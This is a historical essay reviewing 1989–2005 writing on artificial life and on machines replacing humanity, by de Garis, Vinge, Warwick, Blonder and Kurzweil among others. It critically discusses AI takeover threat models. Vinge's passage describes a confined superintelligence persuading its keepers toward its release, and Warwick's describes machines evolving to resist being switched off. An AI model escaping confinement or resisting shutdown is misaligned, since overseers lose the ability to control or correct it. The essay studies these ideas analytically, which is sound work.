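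Self-editing might also make the organisms' values more stable than those of Moravec's machines in space. An organism that designs its offspring could deliberately keep a trait that hampers reproduction, such as concern for humans, if its makers had managed to instill it. Competitors without that concern might still outgrow the organisms that kept it.

Farmer and Belin thought that artificial life would come whether or not scientists studied it, because it would be profitable. They cited a NASA study of machines that would mine aluminium on the Moon, build copies of themselves and catapult metal into orbit. According to the study, 100 metric tons of initial equipment would be enough for the mines to multiply by themselves.

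That gives a company a good reason to build machines that reproduce, but hardly any reason to let them evolve freely. The owner of a lunar mine wants more mines, and loses money if the machines' descendants evolve into something that doesn't deliver aluminium. Butler's argument had a similar gap. To close the gap in their own argument, Farmer and Belin would need to show that owners can't get reproduction without evolution, or that owners would be careless.

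### The date when computers match the brain

Like Moravec, whose *Mind Children* they cited, Farmer and Belin estimated when computers would be as powerful as a human brain. They assumed that the brain has 10 billion neurons that each handle 100 bits a second, or a trillion bits a second in total. Computing power had grown about 1,000-fold every 20 years, doubling about every two years. If this continued, computers would match the brain in about 2025.

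They admitted that their figure for the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000. But computers would gain a factor of 1,000 in 20 years, so even an error that large would only move the date to 2045, or back to 2005. In general, if the brain needs *k* times as much computing as they assumed, the delay in years is

20 × log(*k*) / log(1,000).

A tenfold error therefore costs less than seven years.

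The date is much more sensitive to the rate of growth. If computing power had grown 1,000-fold every 40 years from 1990 on, computers would reach the brain's level in 2060, after 70 years instead of 35. Farmer and Belin took the growth rate from past experience and didn't explain why it should last.

Farmer and Belin thought software would be a harder problem than hardware. A bacterium is far simpler than a brain, and the computers of 1990 may already have been powerful enough to imitate how a bacterium processes information. But nobody knew how to write programs that learn from experience, write other programs and pursue goals in unfamiliar situations. Farmer and Belin could not tell whether this needed a few breakthroughs or a long series of small discoveries. They expected the hardware in 2025. If a few breakthroughs were enough for the software, they expected artificial life to emerge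 fully by the middle of the twenty-first century.

### "The first species to create its own successor"

Farmer and Belin wrote that with artificial life, "we may be the first species to create its own successor". If people did the job badly, the successors might be "cold and malevolent", but if they did it well, the result might be "glorious, enlightened creatures" far more intelligent and wise than humans. They compared the good outcome to Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*, in which children acquire telepathy and become a collective mind. Their parents are proud of them, but can no longer understand them or take part in what they do.

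Farmer and Belin feared war machines most. Countries had found it very hard to agree to dismantle nuclear weapons, even though warheads stay where their owners put them. Weapons that reproduce might be impossible to dismantle even after everyone had agreed. Farmer and Belin thought an arms race between artificial armies would destroy the countries that fought it and leave behind creatures that might be more hostile than their human ancestors. They hoped treaties would prevent anyone from building such weapons.

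This is their most persuasive warning, because it explains why people might get only one chance. But it is hard to reconcile with their claim that economic and political pressures make artificial life inevitable. Those pressures are strongest between military rivals, so if treaties can stop armies from building self-reproducing weapons, they can presumably also stop companies from building self-reproducing mining operations. In that case artificial life is a choice, unless the pressures are too strong for treaties to stop companies, and then treaties probably wouldn't stop armies.

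"No species has persisted forever", Farmer and Belin wrote, and they saw no reason to think that humans were an exception. They argued that shunning artificial life "without deeper consideration" was "a shallow anthropocentrism", like the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe.

No species lasts for ever, but that isn't a reason to accept humanity's replacement. A species can end by changing gradually into another, or it can die out and leave no descendants. Farmer and Belin treated both as part of the natural order, but most people would much prefer the first. Even a species that can't last for ever might have a million years left, and it would lose them all if something ended it this century. The history of earlier species is also a poor guide to what humans should do, because none of them could see its replacement coming and decide whether to build it.

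A better argument is that if humans as they are now can't last forever, keeping things exactly as they are is not an option, and people should ask which successors would be best. They should not reject an artificial successor merely because it is artificial. Someone who accepts all this could still prefer humanity's biological descendants, or want to wait until people know more about the machines. Farmer and Belin directed their charge of shallowness only at people who reject artificial life without thinking, so it doesn't apply to that person.

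They gave one reason to expect the machines to be better than humans: great intelligence "might result in enlightened behavior" beyond anything humans can imagine. But they also wrote that the descendants of war machines could be both highly advanced and hostile. What the machines were like would therefore depend on how they began and how they evolved.

### Evolution in a computer's memory

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware who had studied tropical forests, went further than anyone before him towards solving the problem of brittleness. He described his system, Tierra, in a 1991 paper, and he counted anything as alive if it could copy itself and evolve without a fixed limit. As Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, explained, the programs in Tierra competed for processing time as plants compete for sunlight, and for memory as plants compete for ground.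 It worked as follows:

1. Ray set aside a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions, which he called the soup, and put in one program of 80 instructions. All it could do was copy itself.
2. The program found the markers at its beginning and end, subtracted one position from the other to get its length, asked for that much free memory, and copied itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then ran as a separate program.
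3. Each program got short turns on the processor. No program could overwrite another, but any program could read and run another's instructions.
4. When the soup was about 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper began to delete programs. It generally took the oldest first, and programs that made errors sooner.
5. The system made random changes, including about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

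Ray made the programs less brittle by designing a language for them with only 32 instructions. In most machine languages, a program jumps to a numbered address, so almost any change sends it to the wrong place. A Tierra program instead searched nearby for a matching pattern, much as one molecule in a cell finds another by its shape. The language ran only on a simulated computer. Ray worried that self-copying programs might otherwise evolve into viruses that nobody could get rid of, but outside the simulation these programs were only data and could not run.

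Thomas Ray expected to tinker with his program Tierra for years before anything interesting happened. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, complex ecologies appeared the first time the program ran without crashing.

Parasites appeared early. One small change could turn the marker at the start of the copying code into the marker for the end of the program. A program with this fault measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring without copying code. These offspring reproduced by running their neighbours' copying code. They were shorter than their hosts and could therefore copy themselves faster, but they died off when hosts became scarce, and the two populations rose and fell in turn like those of predators and prey.

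Some hosts then evolved resistance to the parasites, and some parasites evolved a way around it. Other programs took over a parasite's processing time when it ran their code and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites to extinction. These programs were now surrounded by close relatives, and some evolved into a form 61 instructions long that could reproduce only in groups, by passing control from one program to the next. Finally, cheats of 27 instructions placed themselves between members of a group and took control as it was passed along.

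Parasites could also preserve variety. Ray switched off mutation and put 20 sizes of host together. After 30 million instructions, only eight sizes were left. When he repeated the test with one kind of parasite added, 16 sizes, including the parasite, were left after 35 million instructions. Ray was pleased that all this had come from the first creature he designed, and he concluded that it was "rather easy to create life".

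Rennard reports that Claus Emmeche, who wrote a book on the field, later checked Ray's programs against Farmer and Belin's eight criteria and found that they fully met five. Emmeche accepted that the programs could evolve but had doubts about their metabolism, their stability, and their reproduction, which consumes no matter.

But their evolution stalled, and Ray's own long runs showed signs of this. Programs of around 80 instructions dominated while the system executed hundreds of millions of instructions or more, then abruptly gave way to programs of 400 to 800 instructions. Growth usually stopped at that point. Two populations died out soon after their programs grew longer still. Ray had not lowered the mutation rate, and a large share of the copies of a 1,000-instruction program would have contained an error.

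Longer programs were not more complex ones either. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, measured how much of each program affected its behaviour. For a program of *n* instructions, each one of 32 kinds, the measure is roughly

*C* = *n* − log₃₂ *ω*,

where *ω* is the number of programs of that length that behave in the same way. If a program of 80 instructions has 32²⁰ equivalents, for example, then 20 of its instructions make no difference and its complexity is 60. Over a run of six billion instructions, the longest programs grew from 80 to 526 instructions, but Standish found no increase in complexity. Ray's original program scored about 70. One of 397 instructions, which appeared after more than three billion, scored about 34.

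Rennard gives two common explanations. The soup was small and much the same everywhere, so the programs soon ran out of new ways to live, and the rules of its "chemistry" were simple and fixed. Ray later ran a version across a network of university computers, hoping that a more varied environment would help. Programs with several specialized parts survived there, but according to Standish they did not become more complex. In a similar system, Avida, another group gave programs extra processing time when they solved arithmetic problems. Complexity increased, but only because people had chosen the tasks.

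Tierra is therefore weak evidence against the idea that evolution will turn any self-copying program into something intelligent. Six billion instructions would have taken Ray's laptop only about three weeks. A later study, *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, notes that organisms on Earth stayed about equally complex for their first two billion years. It also suggests measuring the complexity of whole ecosystems, since they have clearly become more complex even in periods when individual organisms may not have.

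The experiment gives more support to fears about what evolving machines would be like. Ray's first program could not exploit others, and he did not reward exploitation, but exploitation spread because it helped programs reproduce. Moravec's machines in the asteroids would have faced the same kind of pressure, competing for matter and sunlight instead of memory and processing time.

### George Dyson and the intelligence of networks

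George Dyson, a historian of technology, thought Ray and Langton were looking for artificial life on too small a scale. In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), a book named after Butler's letter, he argued that artificial life was already growing in the world's software and computer networks. Salon's *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?* (1997) contrasted this idea with the older hope that AI would emerge fully formed from a laboratory.

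Dyson drew on Barricelli's experiments of the 1950s, in which numbers formed cooperating clusters. These experiments had also stalled, with a single variety filling the whole memory within a few hundred generations, until Barricelli used different rules in different regions and exchanged numbers between separate runs. Dyson thought the spread of computers had since supplied the variety and space Barricelli lacked. He described operating systems such as MS-DOS and UNIX as organisms that had enlarged the digital world in ways that helped them multiply. He wrote that successful code survived even as companies came and went.

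One objection is that software doesn't evolve by itself, because people write and copy it. Dyson replied that software is like DNA, which also can't do anything without a cell to run and copy it. That answers the objection about copying, but people can choose another program, whereas a cell can't choose to delete parts of its DNA. Dyson's comparison works best when switching programs is expensive, for instance when a business depends on an old system that it can't afford to replace.

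Dyson's larger claim was that all intelligence is collective. A brain is intelligent although its neurons are not, and he believed that people and their machines were forming a global intelligence in the same way. In *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines*, the philosopher Suber admired the book's historical account but thought it gave this claim too little support. He also noted that Dyson expected humans and machines to live in symbiosis rather than as rivals.

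Symbiosis may be less safe than it sounds. A brain depends on its neurons, but they don't choose what it decides. If people became the neurons of a global mind, they might be well looked after and still lose control of the future, which would count as replacement. Dyson seems to have had mixed feelings. In a passage quoted in a Slashdot review, he sided with nature against the machines, "but nature, I suspect, is on the side of machines".

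Dyson was more cautious about Ray's creatures. The biologist Lynn Margulis, in her review of the book for Times Higher Education, *Perfection in grenade throwing* (1998), retold a story about him watching a tape of them with his five-year-old daughter. He told her the creatures were only imaginary, but she insisted they were not, and Margulis agreed with the girl.

### Whether a program can be alive

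Steen Rasmussen, an artificial life researcher, argued for strong artificial life from three premises, which Rennard reproduces: a computer can simulate any physical process, life is a physical process, and there are criteria that distinguish living things from non-living ones. Rasmussen concluded that life in a computer is possible.

The cognitive scientist Harnad (1993), in *Artificial Life*, objected that simulating a process is different from carrying it out. Programs that simulate life, he wrote, "are no more alive than a virtual furnace is hot". Langton had tried to persuade him otherwise in a pub in Flanders. He asked Harnad to imagine a perfect simulation of the early Earth, in which life evolved until it produced a simulated Harnad and a simulated Langton having the same conversation. Langton asked how anyone could say that these two weren't alive. Harnad accepted that everything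 in the real world might have a counterpart in the simulation, but held that the simulation would still be a description, like a very detailed book.

Harnad is right that a simulated furnace gives off no heat, but a computer that simulates a chess player really does play chess. So it matters whether life is more like heat or more like chess, and some properties on Farmer and Belin's list seem to be like heat and others like chess. Tierra's programs don't eat, and it is a stretch to say that they have a metabolism, but they do make real copies of themselves in the computer's memory, using electricity.

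In *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, the philosopher Olson (1997) asked which object is supposed to be alive. He ruled out the program in the abstract because pure information, unlike particular copies of it, doesn't grow, change or die. He thought the most defensible answer was that the organism is a physical thing inside the computer, a spidery arrangement of metal and silicon that the running program holds together. Olson called this answer bold but "not obviously absurd". It would also meet Harnad's objection, since the organism would be a physical object and not a description of one.

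Harnad had relied partly on Searle's story of the man who holds a conversation in Chinese by following written rules. *Artificial Life and the Chinese Room Argument* (2002) replied that the story proves nothing about artificial life. One reason to agree is that the story depends on the man knowing that he doesn't understand Chinese. Nobody can tell by introspection whether a system is alive, and Harnad held that life, unlike the mind, involves no hidden fact beyond the physical ones.

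Even if Harnad is right, his objection doesn't rule out an artificial successor to humanity, because a machine wouldn't need to be alive to take over. He also allowed that artificial systems made of unfamiliar materials could be truly alive if they interacted with the real world in the right ways, so his objection doesn't cover robots that mine ore and build more robots.

Being alive would not make its existence good either. Bacteria are alive, and people kill them by the billion without regret. Farmer and Belin called the successors "the conscious beings of the future" when imagining them looking back on the twentieth century, but consciousness is not among their eight criteria for life. An organism could meet all eight and feel nothing, and a planet full of such organisms would be the zombie world that Good valued at zero.

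## Machines as rivals for dominance, 1989–1999

Hugo de Garis, an Australian who had moved from theoretical physics to AI, feared any machine clever enough to redesign itself, whereas Farmer and Belin mostly feared machines built for war. In a May 1989 essay for a philosophy journal, de Garis predicted that the main political question of the next century would be whether humans or machines should be the dominant species on Earth. Over the following decade the novelist Vernor Vinge, the industrial scientist Greg Blonder and the engineer Kevin Warwick also described intelligent machines as rivals. They were as sure as Moravec that machines would succeed humans, but they did not assume the machines would be kind.

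### De Garis on machines that rewrite themselves

De Garis called such a machine an artilect, short for "artificial intellect". He expected engineers to build brain-like computers within one or two human generations. Signals in electronics travel about a million times as fast as signals between neurons, and a machine could go on adding parts, whereas genes fix the layout of a human brain. He then argued that nobody could count on such a machine to stay friendly:

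1. An artilect will try to improve itself by experimenting with its own structure.
2. It can use its higher-level structures to judge changes lower down. But at the top there are "givens" that nothing else in the machine judges, so if it changes those, it has no standard for telling whether the new version is better.
3. Living things have the same problem, and survival settles it. Machines may have no alternative, in which case they will make changes at random and the versions that are good at surviving will remain.
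4. Any moral code that people built in is part of the structure, so it can change too.
5. People cannot check the changes, because understanding them takes a greater intellect than they have.
6. The machines may therefore lose their sympathy for humans and, if materials run short, remove them.

De Garis pointed out that humans have no qualms about killing mosquitoes or cattle. In a draft of his book *The Artilect War* (2001), he added that a mosquito is a marvel of engineering that no twentieth-century scientist could have built, yet people swat it anyway. He wrote that the machines might respect humans as their parents, as Moravec hoped, but that nobody could be certain of it.

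De Garis objected to the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, which forbid robots to harm people. He accepted that engineers could build fairly intelligent machines that always obeyed such laws. But he thought the laws would not last in a machine that made random changes to itself, and he wrote that "Asimov's robots were not artilects", his term for machines vastly more intelligent than humans.

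The second step is the weakest, because a machine deciding whether to change its top-level goals still has those goals while it decides. If it wants to protect people, it can foresee that it would protect them less without that goal, which gives it a reason to keep it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this view in 1998, writing that a superintelligence would of course not change its most fundamental values. The objection does not refute step 5, however. A machine's goals might change by accident, or might never have been what its makers intended, and people who could not understand its design would not notice. De Garis claimed only that nobody could be sure, and that claim does not depend on the random experiments.

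He also made his argument easier by defining an artilect as a machine beyond human control. This definition does not explain why anyone who could have an obedient machine would build an artilect instead, so he turned to politics for an answer.

### A war over whether to build them

Stopping artilects everywhere would take a world government, and de Garis doubted one would exist within the 20 to 50 years he thought were left. Until then, he expected each military power to argue that it could not stop while the other side might be building smarter robot soldiers. In a companion article, *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), he called for a world conference on the question.

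De Garis also expected some people to want artilects for their own sake. These "Cosmists" would think it a crime on a cosmic scale to hold back the next stage of evolution. Their opponents, the "Terrans", would do whatever it took to stop them because human survival was at stake. He wondered whether the Cosmists could take their work to a distant planet, but he saw that the artilects might come back. Hal Finney, commenting on a mailing list in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997), noted the similarity to Moravec's forecast, in which machines in space leave the Earth alone for a while.

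In the 2005 book, the quarrel became a war. De Garis summarized the sequence of events in a later conference paper, also called *The Artilect War*. Household robots improve every year until their owners notice that the gap between robots and humans is closing. Political parties form around the issue, and opponents of the robots start to murder company heads and burn factories. The Terrans know that they would lose to finished artilects, so they strike first, seizing the world government and beginning to kill Cosmists. They accept a few million deaths to save billions of people. The Cosmists have expected the attack and have weapons ready. A third group, the "Cyborgs", want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, but this brings the war closer because Terrans see little difference between an advanced cyborg and an artilect.

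A first strike makes sense only if the Terrans believe that the machines are nearly finished and that nothing short of killing will stop the builders. If inspectors could show that nobody was close to finishing, the Terrans could safely wait. De Garis did not discuss inspection in the paper, although his scenario includes a world government that could carry it out.

He estimated the death toll by extending a curve through the Napoleonic wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). Deaths grew about twentyfold in the century between the first two, and another twentyfold increase from 1945 would give 1 to 2 billion by the middle of this century. But he based the curve on only three wars, and no war since 1945 has come near the curve.

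His other evidence came from votes he held at the end of his talks, when he asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extinction. They usually split somewhere between 60/40 and 40/60, and he thought such an even split would make the war more bitter. Yet he also noticed that most people, himself included, were deeply torn, and people who are torn are not usually willing to exterminate the other side.

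De Garis believed the stakes were high enough to kill for because machines might so far surpass the human brain. He estimated that a brain handles about 10¹⁶ bits a second, from 100 billion neurons with 10,000 connections each and 10 bits a second per connection. With one bit on every atom, a hand-held machine might handle 10⁴⁰ bits a second, and one the size of an asteroid 10⁵², or 10³⁶ times as much as a brain. He admitted that speed was not enough, since the best supercomputers nearly matched the brain's rate and were far from intelligent, but he expected neuroscience to supply what was missing. Even so, the 10³⁶ figure compares only processing speeds, and he had no way of knowing how much intelligence the extra speed would produce.

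De Garis was building artificial brains himself throughout this period. Ben Goertzel's profile *Hugo de Garis* describes one of his projects, a robot kitten with a billion artificial neurons. De Garis wrote that the likely consequences terrified him, but that the prospect of making something godlike filled him with religious awe. He eventually sided with the Cosmists.

### Vinge on why nobody could hold them back

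Vernor Vinge taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. "Shortly after," he wrote, "the human era will be ended." He saw four ways to get there:

- Computers might "wake up" and be more intelligent than people.
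- A large computer network might do so, together with its users.
- People might become so closely linked to computers that the pair counted as superhuman.
- Biologists might improve the human brain.

The first three routes to superhuman intelligence depend largely on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge therefore said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival the Singularity, meaning a point at which existing models of the world stop working. Humans can try out solutions in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can in the world, and Vinge expected superhuman minds to be as far ahead of humans as humans are of other animals. He took the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence from I. J. Good, but thought Good had not faced its worst consequence, which was that such a machine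 would not be humanity's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits".

Vinge considered that computers might never match the brain. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had agreed with Moravec that they would do so in ten to forty years, but a minority thought single neurons might do so much computing that the machines of the day were too weak by a factor of up to ten billion. Closing that gap would take 33 doublings, or until the late 2050s at one doubling every two years. Vinge thought that in that case progress would stall sooner, because people would be unable to automate the design of increasingly complex hardware.

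Vinge was sure, though, that the Singularity would come if it was possible. Even if every government feared it, he argued, the economic, military and artistic advantages of automation were so great that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. Cade had said much the same about rival states in 1966. But governments do sometimes agree to ban weapons that offer an advantage. In January 1993, two months before Vinge spoke, more than a hundred of them signed a treaty to give up chemical weapons. Superhuman intelligence would be worth far more to an army than nerve gas, so the comparison doesn't refute him. But he needed to show that the advantage was too large, or cheating too easy, for any treaty to hold, and he only asserted this in a few sentences.

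Vinge's argument against confinement was more original. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining superhuman machines with physical barriers or rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than their prisoner. He had little doubt that the prisoner, over years of their own time, could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

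At that ratio, a week outside is about 19,000 years inside, which gives the prisoner a long time to plan an escape. But if the masters take one minute to reply to a message, the prisoner waits nearly two years, and thinking during the wait gives it no new facts about them. The masters can also refuse advice they do not understand, or ask only for answers that are easy to check, such as mathematical proofs. These restrictions would make the machine safer but much less useful, and a rival who took more advice from such a machine would gain an advantage.

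Vinge thought any rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also leave it clearly less able than a machine without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version. De Garis had expected Asimov's laws to fail because the machine would change them. Vinge's objection applied even if the laws worked perfectly, because nobody would want the machines that had them.

He thought human extinction was possible and perhaps not the worst outcome. Superhuman minds would still have uses for minds of human ability, and might run them as components in larger systems, some doing nothing but processing signals. The best outcome he could imagine was that humans would become their own successors. Even then, he thought, a mind that lived and grew for long enough might have little fellow feeling for the person it had once been.

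### Warwick and the off switch

Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, brought the idea to the British public. In September 1995 he told the British Association, which held an annual science festival, that machines could begin to take over by the end of the 21st century. Connor (1995) reported in *Machines 'could take over planet'* that Warwick said people could not rely on robots being "nice and generous" when humans did not treat less intelligent animals that way.

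By 1997 Warwick was predicting faster progress. The publisher's description of his *March of the Machines* (1997) said that robots could be as intelligent as humans in ten years, though the book's jacket allowed up to fifty years for robots to become more intelligent than humans. Bishop, a former colleague at Reading, recalled that Warwick credited existing robots with the brain power of an insect and expected them to reach that of a cat soon.

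Warwick's central argument was that humans dominate the Earth because they are the most intelligent species, that machines will become more intelligent than humans, and that machines will therefore dominate. Times Higher Education quoted his summary, "The sword of life is intelligence," in *Slaves of the machines* (2000).

Warwick himself supplied a counterexample in *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), an article to accompany the book. He wrote that if a superhuman were born with a thousand times the normal brain power, people could probably weigh it down with concrete and drop it in the Thames at night. So intelligence alone does not bring dominance, at least to an individual whom others can reach. Warwick thought machines would be different because their intelligence could spread across a network that people depended on.

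Most of his case rests on that dependence. Companies automate because it saves money. Armies give their weapons more autonomy because a system that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. Warwick imagined an automatic defence network that fires first because it expects the other side's network to do the same, until war becomes a chess game between machines "with humans as the pawns". Switching off one's own network during such a war would be suicidal. He thought the internet was already too large, and people too reliant on it, for anyone to switch it off.

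He added that machines might come to resist, even if they did not start out wanting power. If some of them change in ways that give them a will to survive, they will be harder to turn off and so more likely to remain. This argument is sensible for machines that copy themselves without supervision. But people were still choosing which machines to build, as in Butler's day, and a customer whose machine will not shut down will buy a different make. The argument about dependence avoids this weakness because it does not assume that machines have a will to survive.

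Warwick did not expect people to be able to negotiate with the machines afterwards. In a passage circulated on a mailing list under the subject line *Re: Professor set to 'control' wife by cyborg implant*, he asked why the machines should listen "when they are far more intelligent than we are". He still thought people could act in time and called for a treaty against the spread of such machines.

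### Upgrading humans to keep up

Greg Blonder proposed another remedy, genetic engineering, in *Faded Genes*, a 1995 essay for Wired. He predicted that a more adaptable species, the computer, would drive humans to extinction in 2088. He argued that people could not fight back by smashing chip factories, because society could no longer function without chips. In his view, natural selection was far too slow to help, but genetic engineering had arrived just in time. In the printed version, which Elon University keeps in a database of old predictions, he called speeding up human evolution "our only hope".

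Blonder's date of 2088 does not follow from his figures. He wrote that computers had improved twofold every 30 months for a century, or about a trillionfold over 40 doublings, and that another trillionfold improvement would bring them level with humans. But he estimated that the brain performs 100 trillion operations a second and that this much computing cost $100 million in 1995. If the price halves every 30 months, it falls to $1,000 in about 2036 and to less than a tenth of a cent by 2088. He also expected enough software for such a machine to exist by 2088, which might explain the extra half-century, but he did not say how he had arrived at that date.

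The same curve counts against Blonder's remedy of engineering more capable children. Over a human generation of about 25 years, computers would double ten times and improve a thousandfold. Each generation of engineered children would have to be a thousand times as capable as their parents to keep up. Blonder measured intelligence this way himself when he wrote that machines would be twice as smart and insightful as any human by 2090, one doubling after they caught up. If this measure is too crude, his remedy looks less hopeless, but so does the position of people who don't use it.

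Adding electronics to the brain avoids the wait between generations. Warwick said in 1995 that people would be left behind unless they found ways of "clipping extra power on to our brains", and in 1998 he had an electronic capsule implanted under the skin of his arm to control his computer. De Garis's Cyborgs had the same idea. The electronic part of such a person could keep pace with the machines, but it would soon do nearly all the thinking, and it is hard to see what the biological part would contribute.

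Vinge looked most closely at this route, which he called intelligence amplification. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments and developing direct links to the nervous system. He thought intelligence amplification was probably an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI. He had also hoped it would be clearly safer, but he gave up that hope. One of his readers pointed out that it could create "a rather sinister elite". Humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, and Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

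### What they argued and what they assumed

| | What drives the takeover | When | What humans can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| De Garis | Machines that change themselves, and military rivalry | Artilects 20 to 50 years after 1989, war late in the twenty-first century | Ban artilects, or build them and accept the risk |
| Vinge | Runaway intelligence, and competition that defeats any ban | 2005 to 2030 | Influence how it starts |
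| Blonder | Exponential growth in computing | 2088 | Engineer human genes |
| Warwick | Greater intelligence, automation for profit, arms races, dependence on networks | Machines more intelligent than humans 10 to 50 years after 1997 | Sign a treaty, or add computing power to the brain |

The best-supported premise in this group is that people would find it hard to stop building intelligent machines. De Garis, Vinge and Warwick each described who would gain from continuing and what people would lose by holding back, even if they overstated how hopeless restraint was.

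They said much less about why the machines would do any harm. Vinge and Warwick reasoned mainly from the way humans treat animals, and Blonder wrote only that humans might make good pets or that the computers might not give them a second thought. The comparison with animals shows that greater intelligence does not guarantee kindness, but not that machines would have a motive for cruelty. People farm cattle for beef and swat mosquitoes to avoid being bitten, and machines might not share these motives. De Garis did offer a motive that would apply to a machine, a shortage of materials, but he gave it a single sentence.

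### How colleagues and reviewers answered

Reviewers of *March of the Machines* criticized its treatment of intelligence. Don Braben complained in New Scientist that Warwick never clearly defined the concept, although his whole argument depended on it. Warwick agreed in a later book that intelligence had no generally accepted definition or measure. John Durant, in the New Statesman, objected that Warwick treated machines as people, citing his claim that the chess computer Deep Blue had let Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match after showing him who was the better player. Durant thought computers were expressions of human power: "we use the machines; they don't use us." His description was true of computers in 1997, but Warwick was making a prediction about later machines.

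Durant also wondered why Warwick continued research that Warwick himself thought would end in disaster. One could ask de Garis the same question. Either man could have replied that others would carry on without him, but if every researcher reasons that way, the prediction helps bring itself about.

In 2000, two Russian physiologists, Medvedev and Aldasheva, made the more practical objection that if some machines rebelled, people could use other machines against them, just as societies cope with dangerous individuals. This would work as long as the loyal machines were about as capable as the rebels and did not share the fault that caused the rebellion, but a fault in a widely copied program would affect all the copies at once.

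Some colleagues thought the subject was not worth arguing about. In *Why robots won't rule the world*, Malcolm (2000) was surprised that so many well-educated people took such ideas seriously, and set out to explain why the ideas were "silly". Knowledge (XXG), a copy of an old encyclopedia article on de Garis, quotes Malcolm calling the artilect war "entertaining science fiction horror stories" and Warwick calling it a "hellish nightmare". Salon (1999) reported that The Guardian had dismissed Warwick's implant as "a stunt in cybernetics", while others praised it.

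Vinge's idea of a singularity received the most careful scrutiny. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on it and published 13 replies in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Hanson doubted that machine intelligence would improve at a runaway pace, because people make the easiest improvements first. He argued that computers had made engineers much more capable for decades, but chips had improved at a steady rate because the design problems had become harder too. The philosopher Max More predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", because even a superintelligence would need money, people's cooperation and time to run experiments.

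These are good reasons to expect a slower takeover but weaker reasons to expect none, since machines that took forty years to gain control would still have it. Forty years would, however, give people time to notice problems and change course. In his replies, Vinge still expected a very fast transition but agreed that a slow one would be much safer.

He also described how he might be wrong. Software's capabilities might grow, at most, with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of computing power would then add the same fixed amount, and exponential progress in chips would produce only steady progress in software. He suggested watching how engineers built their largest systems. He would bet on stagnation if they kept specifying everything exactly, but if the most powerful systems became unpredictable and people began to describe them in biological terms, the Singularity was probably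 on its way.

Several of the commentators objected to Vinge's claim that nobody could know anything about the world after the Singularity. Bostrom pointed out that if this were true, people would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because they could not tell what difference their actions would make. It would also undercut the fear of hostile machines, since nobody could say that the machines were more likely to be hostile than friendly. Bostrom thought the machines would have whatever values their makers gave them unless somebody made a serious mistake, and that high intelligence would not by itself make them revolt. This was an early form of what he later called the orthogonality thesis. Vinge kept his intuition that superhuman minds would be beyond human understanding, but he found the milder view increasingly plausible.

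Vinge worried most about a sudden breakthrough during an arms race. Two countries might each believe that the first to build a superhuman mind would win for good. As their spies reported that the other side was close, both would take growing risks in the last few hours. He thought this "might be a real extinction event".

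## From expected succession to avoidable risk, 1999–2014

In the 1990s, most people who expected machines to succeed humanity saw this as the next step in evolution, which humans could do little to influence, whether they welcomed or dreaded it. By 2014, several of the best-known writers on the subject thought the outcome would depend on the goals people gave the first superhuman machines.

In March 1999 Rob Kling, who studied the social effects of computers, held a symposium at Indiana University called "The End of Humanity?" in response to new books by Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The Los Angeles Times, in *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*, quoted him asking of superintelligent machines, "Do they grow, do they spring up or are they built by companies?" Kling thought companies wanted machines for narrow jobs and had little use for general intelligence.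 He was wrong about that, since the best-known AI products are now general-purpose. But he asked a good question, because if companies build the machines, somebody decides what they will be like.

### Kurzweil and the merged human

Kurzweil was as confident as Moravec about the progress of computers, but he expected people to improve along with them and become the successors themselves rather than be left behind. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), implants shrink from visible devices to the size of cells and then of molecules, and people eventually copy their minds into computers, much as Moravec had proposed. By 2099 humans and machines have merged and life expectancy has no limit. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) developed the same forecast.

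He based his dates on what he called the law of accelerating returns, the idea that technology improves exponentially because each advance helps to produce the next. As Kurzweil explained in *Promise and Peril* (2000), he thought the pace of major changes was doubling about every ten years, so that the 21st century would bring around 20,000 years' worth of progress. If the pace doubles every *d* years, a century brings

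(*d* / ln 2) × (2^(100/*d*) − 1)

years of progress at the starting rate. With *d* = 10 this gives about 15,000 years, which is close to his figure. With *d* = 20 it gives about 900. Nobody has an agreed way to count major changes, so it is hard to know which value is nearer the truth.

His forecasts for computing were more definite, and they raise a problem for merging. He expected a computer as powerful as one human brain to cost $4,000 in 2019, and $1,000 to buy the power of 1,000 brains in 2029. A person with the 2029 machine as an implant would do about a thousandth of their computing with their biological brain. The two forecasts imply that computing power per dollar would grow 4,000-fold in ten years. At that pace, a $1,000 upgrade in 2039 would reduce the biological share to one part in four million.

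Kurzweil, like Moravec, thought a person was a pattern that could move from one material to another. On that view, gradually changing a person into a machine kills nobody, so if the worry about replacement is about death, perhaps the machine has not replaced the person.

The size of the biological share does not by itself determine who controls the future. A ship's captain supplies almost none of the power that moves the ship, but understands enough to notice when it is going the wrong way. A brain that does one part in four million of the thinking, however, could only approve conclusions it could not check, and people who overruled their implants would do worse than people who did not. The outcome would then depend on whether the implant pursued what the person had wanted. Putting a machine inside someone's head does not solve the problem of getting it to do that, which researchers now call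 alignment.

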